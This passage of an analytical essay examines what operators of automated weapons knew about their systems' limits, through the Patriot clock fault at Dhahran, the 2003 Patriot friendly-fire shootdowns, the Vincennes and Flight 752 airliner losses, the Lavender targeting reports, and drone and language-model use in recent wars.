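A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second, so the radar was looking in the wrong place.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery protecting the air base at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had moved about five times too far. (The distances assume a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles an hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

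The Army had some warning on 11 February, when the office that maintained the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of running. Because the shift is proportional to running time, it would reach 50 per cent, enough for the Patriot to lose its targets, after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but not how many hours counted as very long. They presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets, since the Patriot's designers had expected it to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries generally stayed in one place.

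The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on difficulties arranging wartime transport. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says the Army gave the upgrade low priority because its specialists did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

The crew therefore lacked one number from the system's behaviour envelope. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20 per cent or less and left the crew without radar for at most four and a half minutes a day. Against this fault, the instruction would have worked as well as understanding the arithmetic, and a tired soldier could have followed it more easily.

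The time limit has to be recalculated when the target changes, because the range gate's shift equals the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. A range gate of the same size would have lasted about 50 hours against aircraft flying at Mach 2, the speed the designers had in mind, compared with 20 hours against a Scud at Mach 5, and less against a faster missile. Someone has to do this arithmetic, but that person can work in a software office in Alabama. For the crew, a functional understanding that the radar's search area drifts further off target the longer the computer runs, and that a restart corrects this, might have made up for the missing number. A crew that knew this would have had little reason to let the system run for four days.

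The case supports the capability view, but it also shows how an army can fail to learn the limits of its own weapon. Portable data recorders were available, but American commanders decided not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs, which is how the fault was discovered.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

Twelve years after failing to fire at Dhahran, the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and about a week later another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery.

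The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls. First, the electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, for which the Army had trained operators to trust the software, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

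Patriot crews fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their 11 targets were friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the loss rate was only about one aircraft in 20,000 sorties, even though many flights must have passed near several batteries. That low rate could easily mislead a crew with a minute to decide whether to believe the screen, because the crew needs to know how often an alarm might be false. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate this precisely, but a rough idea would have been more useful to the crews than general confidence in the system.

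Other people in the Army knew that such errors could happen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Operators' training and procedures did not cover these errors, so crews could go on believing that the Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The organisation's culture also encouraged "trusting the system without question".

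According to *Machine Failing*, however, both operators and pilots knew about most of the Patriot's problems in telling friend from foe, and pilots feared flying where its radars could track them. If so, the crews knew the equipment was unreliable but had not learned what to do about it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in their training and called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

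The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of ignorance. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it, but could not launch anything until a crew made a launcher ready. When radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

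The officer either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. This is basic functional knowledge, like the connections between switches and components that Kieras taught his volunteers. Knowing the source code or an error rate would not have helped. Knowing how the radars interfered with one another might have made the officer more suspicious of the track, but being told "if you make a launcher ready now, it will fire" would have been enough to stop the order.

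Hawley concludes that operators of automated systems often need "a deep knowledge" of them, including how the control algorithms determine their behaviour. Neither shootdown shows that operators need to know that much. The shootdowns better support his call for training on difficult cases, because a crew that had practised with false tracks and misclassified aircraft would have known that the system could be wrong and what to check. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

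Hawley also doubts that knowledge can solve the whole problem. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within a minute, however well they understand it. Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he may be inclined to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had prepared its crews.

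### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job for ships as the Patriot does on land. Both can identify and track threats, recommend that an operator attack them, or attack them automatically unless somebody intervenes. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from a Georgetown University research centre, compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

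Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warned sailors in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction, which is the kind of limitation the Army failed to teach its Patriot crews.

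Yet the same manual instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and could not get a correct response. Because a friendly aircraft may fail to identify itself, the lack of a correct response is a reason for caution, but the manual treated it as a reason to shoot. That may have made sense for a ship facing an incoming missile, but it would be disastrous near a civilian airport. Operators need to learn a system's limitations and how those limitations should affect their decisions.

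The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach was safer. The manual appeared three years after the Navy's own disaster with Aegis and may reflect lessons from it. The systems also differ in design. Aegis crews can switch separate automatic functions on and off, whereas Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Patriot crews may therefore have had fewer opportunities to use what they knew.

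CSET also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Requiring human approval did not help when the person approving had no basis for doubting the machine.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

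The crew seems to have misread the situation under stress. They had the right figures, so knowing the system's error rate would probably not have helped, and it might have made them more confident in their mistake. The display made the mistake easier because it did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. The crew had to work that out by comparing successive readings in their heads or on paper. According to *Machine Failing*, the engineer Matt Jaffe, who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for an indicator of this, but Aegis went to sea without it.

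A later reconstruction suggests that the crew's ignorance of how Aegis worked may also have played a part. Aegis labels each ship and aircraft on the screen with a track number. It may have automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. If the crew then looked up the old number, the system would have correctly reported that the Navy aircraft was descending. A crew that knew numbers could change without an alert might have checked which aircraft the number referred to. Another explanation is that somebody mistook a falling distance for a falling altitude, and the evidence does not settle which is right.

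Trials had given the Navy little chance to discover these problems. Congressional auditors, who had finished their interviews before the accident, found that crews in Aegis sea tests could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of test threats. Such tests can show that the system detects targets, but not whether a surprised crew will read the display correctly.

Operators may also not know that their equipment is misaligned, as Iranian investigators reported in the case of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down the airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. The investigators said that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees and made an airliner climbing away from the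 airport seem to be approaching from another direction. They also said that the unit could not reach its command centre and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, complained that Iran had not supported its account with adequate evidence.

If the account is correct, the crew did not know that their launcher was out of line that day. They could have found out only by checking, because no manual or trial record could show the condition of that particular launcher. With a functional understanding of how the launcher works out direction, they would have known why the check mattered after every move. They also misread the situation, since the airport was still open and airliners had been taking off from it that morning. Either a correct bearing or a list of departures might have saved the aircraft.

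### Design faults and incomplete records

Some critics think cases like these direct attention to the wrong people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is likely to fail. *Machine Failing* makes a similar argument from history, blaming a development process in which soldiers don't try the software until it is too late to change it.

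The missing altitude indicator on the Vincennes and the Patriot's classification errors fit this argument well. Dhahran fits it less well because, although the software was at fault, the crew could have worked around the fault with a 90-second restart. The order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 could also have been avoided without a redesign. Certification would produce a record of likely failures, but the Army would still have to pass that record on to its crews, and it failed at that step before 2003.

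The accident record is also a poor basis for estimating how much any piece of knowledge is worth, because it omits the cases where nothing went wrong. There is usually no inquiry when a crew who are unaware of the clock fault happen to restart their system in time, or when an operator recognises a false track and holds fire. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. Once they have found the fault, the warning that the crew never received looks obvious, although it might have been one of a hundred in a thick manual.

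Much of the evidence is missing or secret. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its findings on the Patriot, and it acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Boards of inquiry also tend to examine the crew more closely than the manufacturer. According to *Machine Failing*, the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. *Machine Failing* includes one success among its four cases, the software that the US Air Force used during the Kabul airlift of 2021, but that is not enough to correct the bias toward failures in the evidence.

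### Lavender and the 90 per cent figure

The evidence on newer targeting software is weaker still, because it comes mostly from unnamed sources and official denials. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. People decided whether to attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but the same question arises about what those people knew.

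According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 per cent accurate. Officers then reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male. They did not have to examine the intelligence behind the system's choice.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot inspect the system or its records.

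If the officers' account is right, they knew one figure from the behaviour envelope and very little about its basis. The main problem was what staff counted as correct. The sample reportedly tested whether people were linked to Hamas, but such a link does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The size of the sample mattered less, because if staff had checked 300 names and confirmed 90 per cent, the true rate for similar names would probably lie between about 86 and 93 per cent. The officers also said that the number of suspects changed with the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant, and a figure measured at one threshold does not hold for a lower one.

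Even if the 90 per cent accuracy figure were sound, about 3,700 names in a list of 37,000 would be wrong, and an average does not show which ones. Some of Abraham's sources said that the system could confuse militants with police officers, civil defence workers and relatives who had similar patterns of communication, or with someone who had taken over a militant's old phone. An officer with this functional understanding would have known what to check, such as who was using the phone now, but the knowledge could hardly have helped anyone who had only 20 seconds per target.

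### Ukraine and language models

In Ukraine, the most common form of autonomy in small attack drones works like the TAF module. The pilot selects a target on a video screen, and the software completes the attack. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

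That figure is part of the behaviour envelope, and a unit can use it to decide how many drones to send, but it doesn't show what happens to the 20 to 30 per cent that miss. A drone that falls in a field and a drone that switches to a nearby ambulance both count as misses, but only the second endangers civilians. The pilot needs to know which conditions, such as smoke or two similar vehicles passing close together, can make the software lose its target or switch to something else. Pilots who fly every day may learn this from experience, as Wood's handlers do. But their experience is incomplete if the video stops before impact, and armies at war have little reason to publish what they learn about such mistakes.

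In public reporting so far, militaries have used language models mainly to handle intelligence. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that US Marines deployed in the Pacific had used them to translate and summarise foreign news. The Marines could check a summary against the original article if they had time and could read the language. It is harder to establish a behaviour envelope for such a model than for the radar-seeking munition, because users can give the model almost any task and a wrong translation can read as smoothly as a correct one.

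In February 2025, the Associated Press reported on an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen a machine translation error that could have put people discussing payments on a target list. The Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher can also mean "payment", and the software chose the wrong meaning. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and the officer caught it because he happened to be there. He also described a system that treated school pupils as possible militants because their names were on an exam list in a spreadsheet titled "finals". Both stories come from this one unnamed officer, and the Israeli military says that its analysts independently check what such systems produce. In both cases, the checker needed to read Arabic and have the original document, but did not need to know how the software worked.
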